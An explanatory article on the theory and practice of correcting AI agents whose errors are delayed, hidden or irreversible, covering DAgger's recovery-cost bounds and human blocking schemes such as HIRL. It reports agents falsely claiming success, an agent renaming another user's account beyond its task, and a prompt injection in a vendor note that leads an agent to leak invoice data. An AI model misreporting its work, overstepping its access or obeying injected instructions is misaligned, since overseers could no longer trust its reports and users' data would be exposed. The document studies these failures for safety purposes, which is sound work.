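# Correcting AI agents whose errors are delayed, hidden or irreversible

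## What does it mean for an agent's error to be delayed, hidden or irreversible?

Interactive correction is a family of methods for improving an AI agent in which a person or a stronger model responds to what the agent did. An AI agent here is a system that carries out a task over many steps by acting on something outside itself. At each step it takes an action, such as running a command, editing a file, sending a message or moving a robot arm, and uses the result to choose the next one. People correct agents by labelling their mistakes, taking over the controls, or retraining them on runs that went wrong.

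These methods rest on two often unstated assumptions, that someone notices the error in time and that someone can repair the damage. Either assumption can fail. People may not notice that a file was deleted until the next audit, an agent may report success on a job it never finished, and an email to a customer cannot be unsent.

The problem is fairly new for language models, and *Designing for Doubt* (2026) traces it to tools. A chatbot that fails produces bad information, which the user can notice and discard, and nothing outside the conversation changes. If the same model has tools, the same misunderstanding changes something that outlasts the conversation. It is hard to know how often the change is permanent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a model to classify individual agent actions and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, with an email to a customer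 as the typical case. At that rate, a million actions would include 8,000 that appear irreversible.

### An agent that tidies files

Take an agent that tidies a company's cloud storage. It can move a file to another folder, archive it (compress it and put it in cheaper storage) or delete it. A run is one tidying job, from the first command to the last.

The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, and sₜ is the state at step t. It includes the folder tree, whether a backup exists, whether a colleague has edited a file since the agent touched it, whether the payroll program is set to read a spreadsheet from its old address, and whether a client has already opened it. Much of this is outside the agent's own machine, and the agent sees only part of the state.

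*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was located. The agent opened the user administration page, renamed the account it had logged in with to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent's memory to an earlier point would not restore the account's original name.

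At each step t, the agent takes an action aₜ. The rule it uses to choose actions is its *policy*, π, which is usually a trained model. The *horizon* T is the number of steps in one run. The number of steps is only a rough guide to how much an agent changes. In the Alex Turner run, the agent took 98 actions but made only two changes to anything outside itself, the renamed account and the misdirected message.

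The cost c(s, a) measures how bad it is to take action a in state s, say 0 for a sensible move and 1 for a mistake. J(π) is the average total cost of a run under policy π. The *expert*, with policy π*, is the person or stronger model whose actions count as correct. Here the expert is the company's storage administrator, who is also the overseer, the person who watches the agent and gives it feedback. A cost can occur later than the action that caused it. If the agent deletes a spreadsheet at step 7 that payroll needs at step 40, the cost occurs at step 40, when payroll fails.

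### How people correct agents

After the agent finishes a run, the administrator labels each state it reached with the action it should have taken there, and the developers train the policy on those labels. For example, if the agent deleted a folder of old contracts, the label for that state is "archive".

It matters that these are the agent's own states. In *behaviour cloning*, the simpler alternative, developers train a policy to copy recorded expert actions and give it no feedback on its own runs, so its training doesn't include the messes that a competent administrator avoids. DAgger, the standard labelling method and the subject of the next section, covers those states but requires expert time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes systems that reduce this time by having the robot request help only in states that look unfamiliar or risky.

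In a *takeover*, the overseer takes control from the agent during a run. The administrator sees the agent about to empty a folder, pauses it and does the next few moves by hand. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) prefer takeovers for practical reasons when the expert is human. Under plain DAgger, the expert supplies actions without fully controlling the system, which is less safe. A human expert is also likely to feel a lag between command and response, which makes the labels worse. Their version, which they tried on a driving task, lets the expert decide when to take control.

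Retraining on failures means collecting the runs that went wrong, pairing them with what should have happened, and training again. The corrections often come from takeovers. In *RoboCopilot* (2025), a person takes over when the robot's policy fails, and the developers keep fine-tuning the policy on what the person did so that it needs less help over time.

### Late, out of sight, beyond repair

*Detection delay* is the time between the decision that caused a harm and the discovery of that harm. A *hidden error* is one that does not show in what the overseer observes when giving feedback. An *irreversible error* is one after which no practical sequence of actions restores what was lost. Each can occur without the others, though they are easy to confuse because the worst accidents involve all three.

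Suppose the agent moves a folder of invoice templates to the wrong department. The move appears in the activity log, which the administrator has open, among 900 other lines. Three weeks later someone asks for a template, and one command puts the folder back. The delay was long, but the evidence was in plain view and the repair took a second. Overlooked evidence of this kind is common. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, and 72% of them contained, before the failure, an observation or message that contradicted the error. In 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. (The overlooking there was by agents, as these runs had no human overseer.)

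Now suppose the agent reports that it has archived 200 files when the archive command failed on 12 of them. The administrator has no way to tell and approves the run based on the report. A minute later, an automatic file count reveals that 12 files are missing, and a second attempt archives them. This error was hidden from the person giving feedback, but it was neither delayed nor irreversible.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent claims completion but the recorded state of the system contradicts the claim. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, false success made up 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly signal completion, with rates for individual models ranging from 13% to 89%. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) examines a system that operates computers through their graphical interface and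 finds that, in 111 of its 125 failed tasks, the system reported success while the real state was wrong. Whether an error is hidden depends on where the overseer looks. An overseer who read only the closing messages would have caught almost none of these 111 failures, while one who opened the files might have caught most.

An error is irreversible if, for example, the agent permanently deletes the only copy of a scanned lease. Even if the administrator is watching the screen and notices within a second, they can't restore the file.

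Moving a file can be as irreversible as deleting it. Say the agent moves a salary spreadsheet into a folder that the company shares with a client, and the client opens it. Moving the file back restores the folder tree but doesn't change what the client now knows. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) makes the same point about software, where reverting a local file does not retract a release. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist. Whoever does the restoring must already have the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The spreadsheet case fails only the third requirement, but exact restoration is impossible unless all three are met.

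Because the definition includes the word "affordable", irreversibility comes in degrees and depends on who is paying for the repair. A lost lease takes an afternoon to replace if the tenant can send a copy, but replacing a thousand leases from tenants who have since moved away would cost more than the company will ever pay.

Irreversibility can also grow with time, so in practice it depends on how long an error stays delayed or hidden. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on small text files that an agent had edited. Restoring the whole file from a saved copy worked in all four test files when nobody had changed them since. When a colleague had later edited a different paragraph, the same restoration erased the colleague's work in all four. A more careful merge removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's, but it left the file unchanged when both edits fell on the same line. A mistake that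 one command could fix at first may therefore later be fixable only by losing a colleague's work. Anthropic's 0.8% cannot reflect this, since it comes from looking at each action in isolation.

### A wrong decision at step 7

The *point of no return* is the last step at which an available action can still prevent the harm. Here is a storage run with a horizon of T = 50.

| Step | What happens | What correction can do for this run |
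|---|---|---|
| 7 | The agent takes a folder of signed leases for temporary scans and puts it in the trash | Stop the action before it takes effect |
| 8 to 11 | The folder sits in the trash | Restore it with one command |
| 12 | Point of no return | Restore it, for the last time |
| 13 | The agent empties the trash; no other copy exists | Nothing |
| 40 | A clerk asks for a lease and finds the folder gone | Nothing |

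The detection delay is 33 steps. An overseer who noticed at step 12 would have lost nothing, but the clerk is 28 steps too late. **Correction can save the present run only if the error is discovered before the point of no return**, and most of the later questions depend on this condition. After that point, correction can only improve later runs. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) makes the same distinction between repairing the task at hand and carrying lessons over to future tasks. The administrator can still label the state at step 7 "keep", which may improve next month's run but won't recover the leases.

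Early discovery is necessary but not sufficient. In the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 31% of cases, but no response fully removed the bad state. The agents typically made a new plan but kept the false belief behind the old one.

The proportions in the storage example are realistic. The original fault comes 0.14 of the way through that run, and the visible symptom appears another 0.66 of the run later. Across 88 of their runs, Wang and colleagues report medians of 0.18 and 0.67 for the same measures. They define the symptom as the step where the failing answer goes out or the run ends, which is when somebody could have noticed the error, though actual discovery may come later.

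Measuring the point of no return takes more effort, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 47 failed runs of a coding agent, restarted the agent many times from successive steps of each run, and counted how often it succeeded. The largest fall in its chances came early, a median of 28% of the way through the run, and the point of no return followed a median of 6 steps later, which leaves an overseer little time to intervene.

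Their definition differs slightly from the one used here. They count a run as lost once they are 95% confident that this agent has at most a 15% chance of succeeding within its remaining step budget. A human expert with more time could presumably rescue some of those runs, so their figure is best read as the point after which the agent is unlikely to recover on its own.

In *PIVOT*, Zhang, Popa and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in travel planning between when an error becomes locked in and when it becomes visible. A rule-based check caught a visible conflict in 27 of 112 failed runs, and in all 27 the wrong value first appeared when the agent assembled its final plan. To find where the error became locked in, they kept the first k steps of a run, had a fixed model finish the job, and looked for the last k at which it could still succeed. Of the 20 cases they could label this way,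 14 locked in mid-run, 4 at the first step and only 2 at the last. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the coding results.

### States that cannot be left

An *absorbing state* is one the agent cannot leave, whatever action it takes. It is the limiting case of irreversibility. Restoring a folder from the trash takes one command, while collecting copies from tenants might take a month. As the effort of repair grows without limit, the situation approaches an absorbing state, which no expert could escape, however much time remained.

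From step 13 on, the storage system still moves files, but the agent can reach only states in which the leases are gone, and it stays in those states until the run ends. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) describe a similar situation in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*. Working with intensive-care records, they call a patient's condition a dead-end if the patient will die whatever treatment comes next. A dead-end comes before death, the absorbing state, sometimes by many steps, and doctors still have treatments to choose from during that time. The states just before a dead-end may be the last chance to act, as step 12 was for the leases.

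If each step without the leases costs 1, emptying the trash at step 13 of 50 costs 37, and with a horizon of 500 it would cost 487. If the folder were still in the trash and the expert needed two steps to restore it, the cost would be 2 at either horizon. The *recovery cost* is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert acts from then on, and DAgger's guarantees depend on it staying small.

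In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) write that nearly all of learning theory assumes an agent can make up for any error. Their counterexample, "Heaven or Hell", has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell beforehand which is which. If it picks wrongly, the agent and anyone watching may see the low reward on the next step, but by then it is too late to avert the harm in this run. A correction would have to arrive before the action took effect.

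## Why do DAgger's guarantees depend on an expert who can recover from mistakes?

Suppose the developers train a policy to clone the storage administrator's behaviour from a month of recordings, then test it on recordings it has not seen. The policy disagrees with the administrator in a fraction ε of the test states, say 1%. The test states all come from the administrator's own runs, so the test doesn't show how the policy behaves after its own mistakes.

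Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the worst case, which Ross and Bagnell had proved a year earlier:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, so a run of T steps has a total cost of at most T. Until its first disagreement with the expert, the cloned policy acts exactly as the expert would. The chance that it ever disagrees is therefore at most the sum of its error rates on the expert's states, which is Tε. After a disagreement, it may be in a state that the expert's recordings don't cover, and in the worst case every remaining step has a cost of 1. Disagreements therefore add at most Tε × T = T²ε to the expected cost.

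Quadratic growth does occur in an example by Kääriäinen that Ross and colleagues cite, where a model predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. If the model errs 1% of the time when it sees the correct previous item, it would average one mistake over 100 items if it always saw the correct one. When it has to rely on its own predictions instead, their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes.

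### How DAgger collects its data

DAgger changes which states the expert labels. In the storage example it works like this:

1. The administrator works alone, and the developers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. That policy does the job itself for T steps.
3. The administrator goes through the states it reached and labels each with the right action.
4. The developers add these labels to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole collection.
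5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for N rounds and keep the policy that does best in validation.

In step 3, the administrator's action goes into the dataset but doesn't change the storage. If the agent deleted a folder, the folder stays deleted, and the label records that the agent should have kept it.

In step 2, the expert can optionally choose the action in a fraction β of the time steps. Early policies make many mistakes and reach states that later policies will never see, so some expert control keeps the data relevant. The average of β over the rounds must approach zero, because otherwise the data would come from a mixture of learner and expert. Ross and colleagues report that the simplest schedule, full expert control in the first round and none afterwards, often works best.

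DAgger's guarantee relies on training on all the labels, not just the latest batch, so that each new policy is the one that would have done best across all the states collected so far. For suitable loss functions, this rule has a property called no regret: over many rounds, the average error of the policies approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Let ε_N be that best policy's average error. With unlimited runs per round and on the order of T rounds (ignoring logarithmic factors), at least one of the policies has an error rate, on the states it visits itself, of at most ε_N plus a term of order 1/T, a guarantee that cloning does not provide.

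### Switching from learner to expert one step at a time

A low error rate on the learner's own states still has to become a low cost. Ross and colleagues do this with a series of imaginary handovers. Let J(π, t) be the average cost of a run in which the learner takes the first t steps and the expert takes the rest. Then J(π, 0) is the expert's cost J(π*), J(π, T) is the learner's cost J(π), and the gap between them is a sum of small changes:

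J(π) − J(π*) = Σₜ [J(π, t) − J(π, t − 1)], with t running from 1 to T

The term for step t compares two runs. The learner acts in steps 1 to t − 1 of both, so both reach step t with the learner's distribution of states. At step t, the learner acts in one run and the expert in the other. The expert acts in both from step t + 1 onwards.

Let Q*(s, a) be the expected cost of the rest of the run if somebody takes action a in state s and the expert acts from then on. The term is then the average of

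Q*(s, π(s)) − Q*(s, π*(s))

over the states that the learner reaches at step t. If learner and expert choose the same action, this is zero. If they differ, it is at most u, the recovery cost. So the term is at most u times εₜ, the learner's chance of disagreeing with the expert at step t. The εₜ average ε over the run and therefore add up to Tε, which gives

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

This is their Theorem 2.2. DAgger supplies the small ε, and u has to come from the environment and the expert.

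In the storage run with T = 50, the sum assigns a loss of about 2 to step 7, when the agent put the leases in the trash, and 37 to step 13, when it emptied the trash. Nearly all of the loss falls on step 13, although the original mistake was at step 7.

The expert's ability to recover matters, even though no expert actually takes over after a mistake, because DAgger trains the learner on expert labels for the states its own mistakes lead to. A policy that agrees with the expert in 99% of the states it visits will usually also do what the expert would do after a mistake. If the expert could recover in two steps, the learner usually will too.

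### When u is small and when it grows to T

If the expert soon returns to the kind of state it would have been in without the mistake, u stays constant however long the run is. Ross and colleagues show that when the influence of the past fades exponentially at a rate δ per step, u is of order 1/(1 − e^(−δ)), which is about 2.5 for δ = 0.5 and about 100 for δ = 0.01. If the effect of a mistake never fades, it adds to the expert's loss at every remaining step, and u is of order T. Replacing u with T in the bound gives T²ε, the same growth as for cloning.

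Defining cost as disagreement with the expert makes u equal to 1 in any environment. One wrong action then adds 1 to the cost, and the expert adds nothing afterwards because it never disagrees with itself. The bound becomes Tε even if the wrong action destroyed the only copy of a lease. This bound is correct for the number of disagreements, but it doesn't measure the damage they cause. When a paper reports that DAgger's error grows linearly with the horizon, the meaning of that result depends on which cost the paper used.

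Hidden and delayed errors also raise u, even when the damage can be repaired. The theorem's expert responds to the actual state, but a real administrator relies on the activity log. If the log doesn't record that the leases are in the trash, an administrator who takes over after step 7 won't restore them, and the recovery cost of that step is 43 instead of 2. If the administrator notices after ten steps, the recovery cost is about ten plus the time the repair takes. An irreversible error has a high recovery cost even if the expert sees it immediately.

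A high u also increases the number of rounds DAgger's guarantee requires. To extend the error guarantee to an arbitrary cost, Ross and colleagues need on the order of uT rounds if each has unlimited runs, or u²T² rounds if each has a fixed number of runs (again leaving out logarithmic factors). At T = 100, the second figure is on the order of 10,000 if u = 1 and 100 million if u = 100. These round counts are sufficient in the worst case, and DAgger may need far fewer in practice. But a few more rounds are unlikely to preserve the guarantee when the expert cannot recover from a mistake, such as going over a cliff.

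### A hundred steps with a 1% error rate

Suppose a policy runs for 100 steps and has an independent 1% chance of making a mistake at each one. If each mistake adds one unit of loss and the policy then carries on as before, the expected total loss is 100 × 0.01 = 1.

Now suppose that the first mistake is permanent and costs one unit at that step and every later one. The chance that the policy has made a mistake by step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Adding this up over the 100 steps gives an expected cost of about 37, even though the policy is just as accurate as before. The handover sum also gives 37 if we multiply the chance that the first error comes at step t by the number of steps from t to the end. T²ε would be 100, which is too high because it counts every error as if it came at the start.

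About 63% of these runs contain a permanent error. Reducing that to 1% requires an error rate ε that satisfies (1 − ε)ᵀ = 0.99.

| Steps per run | Expected cost at a 1% error rate, each error costing 1 | Expected cost at a 1% error rate, first error permanent | Error rate for a 1% chance of a permanent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 1 in 9,950 steps |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9,901 | 1 in 995,000 steps |

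So a run that is 100 times longer needs an error rate 100 times lower to keep the same risk. This calculation assumes that every mistake is fatal, which is far too strict for an agent that mostly moves files. For a real agent, the last column applies only to the rate of *irreversible* errors. An agent could misfile one document in a hundred and still be acceptable if it wrongly deleted only one in a million.

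### Recovery in one step, in k steps, or never

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, built three small environments to isolate the effect of recovery. Each has one good state with zero cost, and every other state has a cost of 1 per step. The expert uses one action to stay in the good state and another to return to it from any other state. The environments differ in how long that return takes. The table's formulas omit constant factors, and its numbers are for T = 100, ε = 1% and k = 5.

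| Way back to the good state | Behaviour cloning | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| One step | T²ε = 100 | Tε = 1 |
| k steps | T²ε = 100 | kTε = 5 |
| None | T²ε = 100 | T²ε = 100 |

(The error rate refers to the expert's states for cloning and to the learner's own for DAgger.)

Cloning can do badly even when a single step would return the learner to the good state. The expert never leaves that state, so its recordings don't show the action that leads back, and a cloned policy that slips once may stay outside for the rest of the run. DAgger fixes this problem because the learner's own runs pass through the bad states, and the expert labels them with the action that leads back. In the environment with no way back, no such action exists, so the expert's labels don't help.

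Spencer and colleagues also looked at methods that need no new labels, but removing the interactive expert does not remove the recovery problem. One method, FAIL, trains the learner to reach the same distribution of states as the expert. Its error grows with Tε if recovery takes one step, but with T²ε if it takes longer. Another method reweights the old recordings towards the states that the learner visits. It works only if the expert visited those states at least occasionally, and its guarantee still contains u.

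A bound can be linear in T on a cliff if ε is defined differently. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) analyses methods that compare the learner's whole runs with the expert's, including the states the learner reaches. In its cliff example, the learner takes the fatal action at the first step with probability ε and spends the remaining T − 1 steps at the bottom. The comparison counts every step of that run as a discrepancy, so the average discrepancy per step is ε and the loss is εT. Under DAgger's definition, the learner disagrees with the expert only at the first step, so its average error rate is ε/T. Multiplying that rate by T steps and by u, the extra loss from a mistake, which is T here, also gives εT. The first analysis includes the loss after the fall in the error rate, while DAgger's includes it in u.

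Quadratic growth shows up less often than one might think, at least in standard tests. Spencer and colleagues trained cloned policies on 25 expert runs in common simulated control tasks, and most came close to the expert. Cloning scored 5,349 against the expert's 5,496 on a simulated two-legged walker, and 4,605 against 4,487 on a simulated running "cheetah". They attribute this to the tasks, in which the learner can represent the expert's policy almost perfectly and ε can fall close to zero. When ε is small enough, multiplying it by T² still gives a small number. Good benchmark scores for cloning are therefore evidence about ε, but little evidence of how much harm an error does in an environment where the learner cannot recover.

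### What an expert's label buys

DAgger uses a lot of expert time, so its advantage has to be large enough to justify the labelling. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, analyse STAGGER, a version that needs less labelling per round. In each round, the learner does one run, the algorithm picks one state from it at random, the expert labels that state, and the policy is updated immediately.

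Their analysis uses rewards instead of costs. R is the most reward that a run can earn, μ is the recovery cost in units of reward, and B is the number of candidate policies, one of which they assume to be the expert's. With N labels, STAGGER's policy falls short of the expert by an amount of order

μH · log B / N

where H is their symbol for the horizon T. For cloning with M complete expert runs, the shortfall is of order R · log B / M.

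The bound for cloning is the probability that a run departs from the expert at all, multiplied by the full value of the run. The bound for STAGGER is the expected number of departures in a run, multiplied by the value lost in repairing each one. STAGGER's bound can therefore only be smaller if a repair loses little value compared with losing the whole run.

The comparison also depends on C, the price of one interactive label relative to one recorded state and action, where C is at least 1. The money for N labels buys CN/H expert runs, so the bound on cloning's shortfall becomes RH · log B / (CN). Dividing STAGGER's bound by this gives μC/R, so STAGGER has the better guarantee only if C is well below R/μ. Suppose a run can earn at most R = 100 and C = 5. STAGGER's bound is then a twentieth of cloning's if μ = 1, and the two are equal if μ = 20. If one mistake can forfeit the whole run, μ =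 100 and STAGGER's bound is five times cloning's. The two would be equal only at C = 1, so in this case these upper bounds show no advantage from interaction.

Li and Zhang's definition of μ has a sign error. They require Q − V ≤ μ, where Q is the expert's expected reward after some action and V is its expected reward if it acts throughout. A harmful action makes Q smaller than V, so the condition as printed puts no limit on harm. An optimal expert would satisfy it with μ = 0 on the edge of a cliff. The condition should be V − Q ≤ μ, which is also what the result needs. The lemma used to prove the result has the same error. Swamy and colleagues avoid the problem by taking the absolute value of the difference, and Ross and colleagues work with costs, for which Q − V is the correct order.

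Li and Zhang compared STAGGER with cloning on four simulated control tasks with 1,000 steps per run. On several tasks, STAGGER matched or beat cloning with half as many labels, though the gains were smaller on the easier ones.

### A cliff starves DAgger of data

Li and Zhang also constructed an environment to show how fatal errors affect learning itself. The expert spends most of its time on the edge of a cliff, where any wrong action causes a permanent fall. Occasionally it moves to a safe slope, where a wrong action leads to a rest area that the learner can leave only if it knows the right action.

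The expert never enters the rest area, so the recordings never show the exit, and a cloned policy that slips on the slope stays in the rest area until the run ends. STAGGER instead has trouble getting labels at the edge, because an untrained policy goes over almost at once and spends nearly all of its run at the bottom of the cliff. Li and Zhang show that a run reaches at most two unlabelled edge states on average, so a state picked at random for labelling from a run of H steps has at most a 2/H chance of being one of them.

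With 100 steps per run and 200 edge states, their bound implies that a policy trained on 1,666 labels still has at least a 50% chance of losing half or more of the expert's reward. Each label took one run by the learner, and under the construction's probabilities, the learner would go over the cliff in well over a thousand of those runs.

The remedy is to start with recordings and interact afterwards. In the same setting, with a large enough slope, about 17 expert runs and at most three interactive labels are enough to match the expert with a probability of at least one half. The 17 runs contain 1,700 recorded states, so this saves no labels at this size, although the saving grows with the horizon. But the learner learns the edge from the recordings before it acts, so it only has to make mistakes to learn how to leave the rest area. This seems to me the paper's most useful practical lesson.

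For agents in general, it suggests using demonstrations for irreversible actions, and interactive correction only where mistakes are safe to make.

Even when the expert cannot recover from mistakes, interactive learning need not have a worse guarantee than cloning, as earlier analyses had suggested. In an appendix, Li and Zhang analyse a variant called TRAGGER, in which the expert labels every state of each run. After N runs, its shortfall is at most 2R(log B + 2 log(1/δ))/N with probability 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. This bound has the same order as the one for cloning with N expert runs, and it does not depend on μ. In the experiments, though, TRAGGER often did worse than cloning, because early policies went off course and the expert still had to label the rest of the run. The guarantee also counts only labels and ignores any harm from a fall during training,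 since Li and Zhang assume that interaction with the environment is free.

### Whose recovery matters?

All of these results measure how well the *expert* recovers. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) doubt that this is the right measure when the learner cannot fully imitate the expert, but they leave the question open. Such learners are common in robotics. For example, a person can feel a peg slide into a hole, while a robot arm without a sense of touch may bring the peg close and then fail to insert it.

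The storage agent example supports this doubt. Suppose the administrator can restore deleted folders from a backup, but the agent has no permission to use it. The expert's recovery cost, u, is then only 2. But after its first deletion, the agent disagrees with the administrator at every remaining step, because the right action is always "restore the backup" and the agent can't take it. With 100 steps and a 1% chance of a first deletion at each step, the agent spends about 37 steps per run in disagreement. Theorem 2.2 still holds, with an error rate of 37% and a bound of 2 × 100 × 0.37 = 74. But the high error rate can't be predicted from the low u, and more labels won't reduce it.

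A measure based on the learner's own ability to recover would account for this case. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues propose a condition on how well the learner's available policies can improve on one another, but they acknowledge that it also has a gap, because it does not reflect that no policy can recover on a cliff.

### What survives when the expert cannot recover

If the developers can reset the environment, DAgger still learns the right action just before an irreversible error. Suppose the agent empties the trash with the leases in it. The developers restore the storage, the administrator labels the state before the deletion "take the leases out first", and the next policy is less likely to repeat the error. Emptying the trash still has the same recovery cost, so the improvement comes entirely from a lower error rate in the states where an error is irreversible. The table above shows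 how low that rate has to be.

Many of the labels are useless in the meantime. With a 1% chance of a fatal error at each step, about 37 of the 100 states in an average run come after the fall, when no action makes a difference. With a 10% chance, which is plausible for an early policy, about 90 do. Developers could save expert time by ending each run at the fall, if they can detect it.

The natural way to get resets for a language-model agent is to use a sandbox, here a copy of the company's storage that the developers restore after every run. A stronger model can serve as the expert, and since it can produce both demonstrations and labels, C may be close to 1, which favours DAgger as long as μ is small. But a smaller model may be unable to imitate a larger one in every state, and then the doubt about the expert's recovery applies.

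A good result in the sandbox may not carry over to deployment, partly because the sandbox may not contain everything that an action can affect. If the agent moves a salary spreadsheet into a shared folder, a client might read it in deployment before the move is reversed. The sandbox has no client, so a reset undoes the move completely. The stronger model can still label the move as wrong, but only if it takes the client into account. Scoring the agent on the final folder tree would make the error look repairable when in deployment it is not.

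The error rate may also differ between the sandbox and deployment. In Theorem 2.2, ε is the policy's error rate on the states it reaches in the environment where it works. Real storage has folders and permissions that the copy lacks, and colleagues use it in ways the copy doesn't reproduce, so the policy may err more often there. Cloning has the same kind of problem, because it trains the policy on states the expert reaches, which can differ from those the policy reaches.

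Testing for rare errors also takes many runs. To be 95% confident that at most 1% of runs contain an irreversible error, developers need 299 independent runs without one. At 10,000 steps per run, that is almost three million steps. A sandbox makes such a test possible, but a run counts as error-free only if a person or program checks the actual final state, not just the agent's report.

Outside the sandbox, DAgger's data collection can cause permanent damage, because it lets the learner err and only afterwards asks the expert what the right action was. If the agent empties the real trash in round 3, the company's leases are gone when round 4 starts, and the label from round 3 can only protect the remaining documents. Letting the expert control some fraction of the steps reduces the risk in the early rounds, but that fraction has to shrink towards zero. Takeover variants such as HG-DAgger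 execute the expert's action as well as adding it to the dataset, which can prevent the loss if the expert steps in before the irreversible action takes effect.

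## Can a person watching the agent stop the error before it happens?

An overseer can stop an irreversible action before it takes effect by blocking it or by taking over from the agent. With blocking, the agent proposes each action and waits for the overseer to approve or replace it. This gives the overseer time to think but requires a decision on every proposal. With a takeover, the overseer steps in only when something looks wrong, but has to act quickly because the agent doesn't wait.

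### A person blocks, then a classifier

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, applied blocking to reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. Such an agent normally has to cause a disaster, or something like one, before it learns to avoid it. They wanted an agent to learn a whole task without a single catastrophe, by which they meant anything the overseer finds unacceptable even at the start of training. Their scheme, HIRL (human intervention reinforcement learning), works like this:

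1. A person watches every step. If the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person sends a safe one to the environment instead, and the agent receives a penalty. The system records every proposal and whether the person blocked it.
2. The developers train a classifier, the Blocker, to predict the person's decisions. They choose a cautious threshold, so that it blocks some harmless actions but misses as few catastrophes as possible.
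3. The Blocker replaces the person and stays in place for as long as the agent runs.

The researchers tested HIRL on three Atari games. Two of them oversaw slowed-down play for about 4.5 hours at the start of training, and the Blocker then oversaw 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed. Losing an Atari game does no real harm, so the researchers chose certain outcomes to count as catastrophes. These were moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

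Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With HIRL, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 5,000 to 100 per million frames but did not stop. The Blocker failed on situations unlike those in its training data. The person's labeling mistakes had also made an earlier version worse, allowing 2,000 deaths per million frames. The researchers cut that rate to 100 by spending 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among its 20,000 training frames.

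Saunders and colleagues tested whether the penalty alone would eventually be enough by penalising agents for catastrophes without blocking them. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but they never stopped altogether. In Pong, the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which an agent loses something it learned earlier as training continues. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action drifted between about one in a billion and three in ten. It stopped trying such actions only when the researchers switched off further learning and made it always take its most probable action. An agent that keeps learning therefore needs the block even after it seems to have learned to avoid catastrophes.

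### Catastrophes without a last chance

Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe *locally avoidable* if the agent can avert it by changing course just beforehand. In Pong, for example, the paddle can move up just before it enters the forbidden zone. Losing a point is often not locally avoidable, because the critical error came hundreds of frames earlier.

All three experiments used only locally avoidable catastrophes. The overseer had to recognise that a catastrophe was imminent and know one action that would avert it, which takes no skill at the game. The perfect record in Pong is therefore no evidence that a person could have prevented lost points.

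A locally avoidable catastrophe can still be prevented immediately before the harm occurs. For example, an overseer can save the leases by blocking the storage agent's command to empty the trash. But suppose that at step 7 the agent archives a renewal notice from the company's backup provider without reading it. The backup lapses, and at step 40 a disk fails. By then the files can't be recovered. The overseer could have blocked the agent from archiving the email at step 7, but only by predicting a consequence 33 steps ahead from an action that looked routine.

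An error can also be easy to stop at the last moment but hard to recognise. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an external auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report file. The agent then asks for permission to send the report to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, the agent may use the email tool, and the file name looks ordinary. Refusing would prevent the leak, but the reason to refuse is that the agent copied the raw rows into the file several steps earlier.

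### Why rare catastrophes cost more to watch for

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour that HIRL needs with a simple formula:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the average time a person takes to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs in its training data. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. Their product is 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

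The ratio was so low because an untrained agent often enters the forbidden zone. Once the agent had learned to avoid it, ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that already avoided the zone this well, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of continuous watching. Those examples taught the classifier one simple rule, that the paddle shouldn't go near the bottom of the screen.

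The better the agent already behaves, the longer a person has to watch it to collect the data for a reliable Blocker. The classifier still needs its 120 examples, and when catastrophes are rarer, the person has to look through more harmless actions to find each one. Watching also becomes duller. With one catastrophe per 100,000 observations (ρ = 100,000) and 0.8 seconds per observation, the overseer would see one catastrophe in every 22 hours of watching.

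The researchers suggest lowering ρ by using agents that seek out catastrophes early in training, but note that some catastrophes only become possible late in a task. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player can fall off ledges in many different rooms, they estimate that an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all those rooms, and that a person would need at least a year to watch them.

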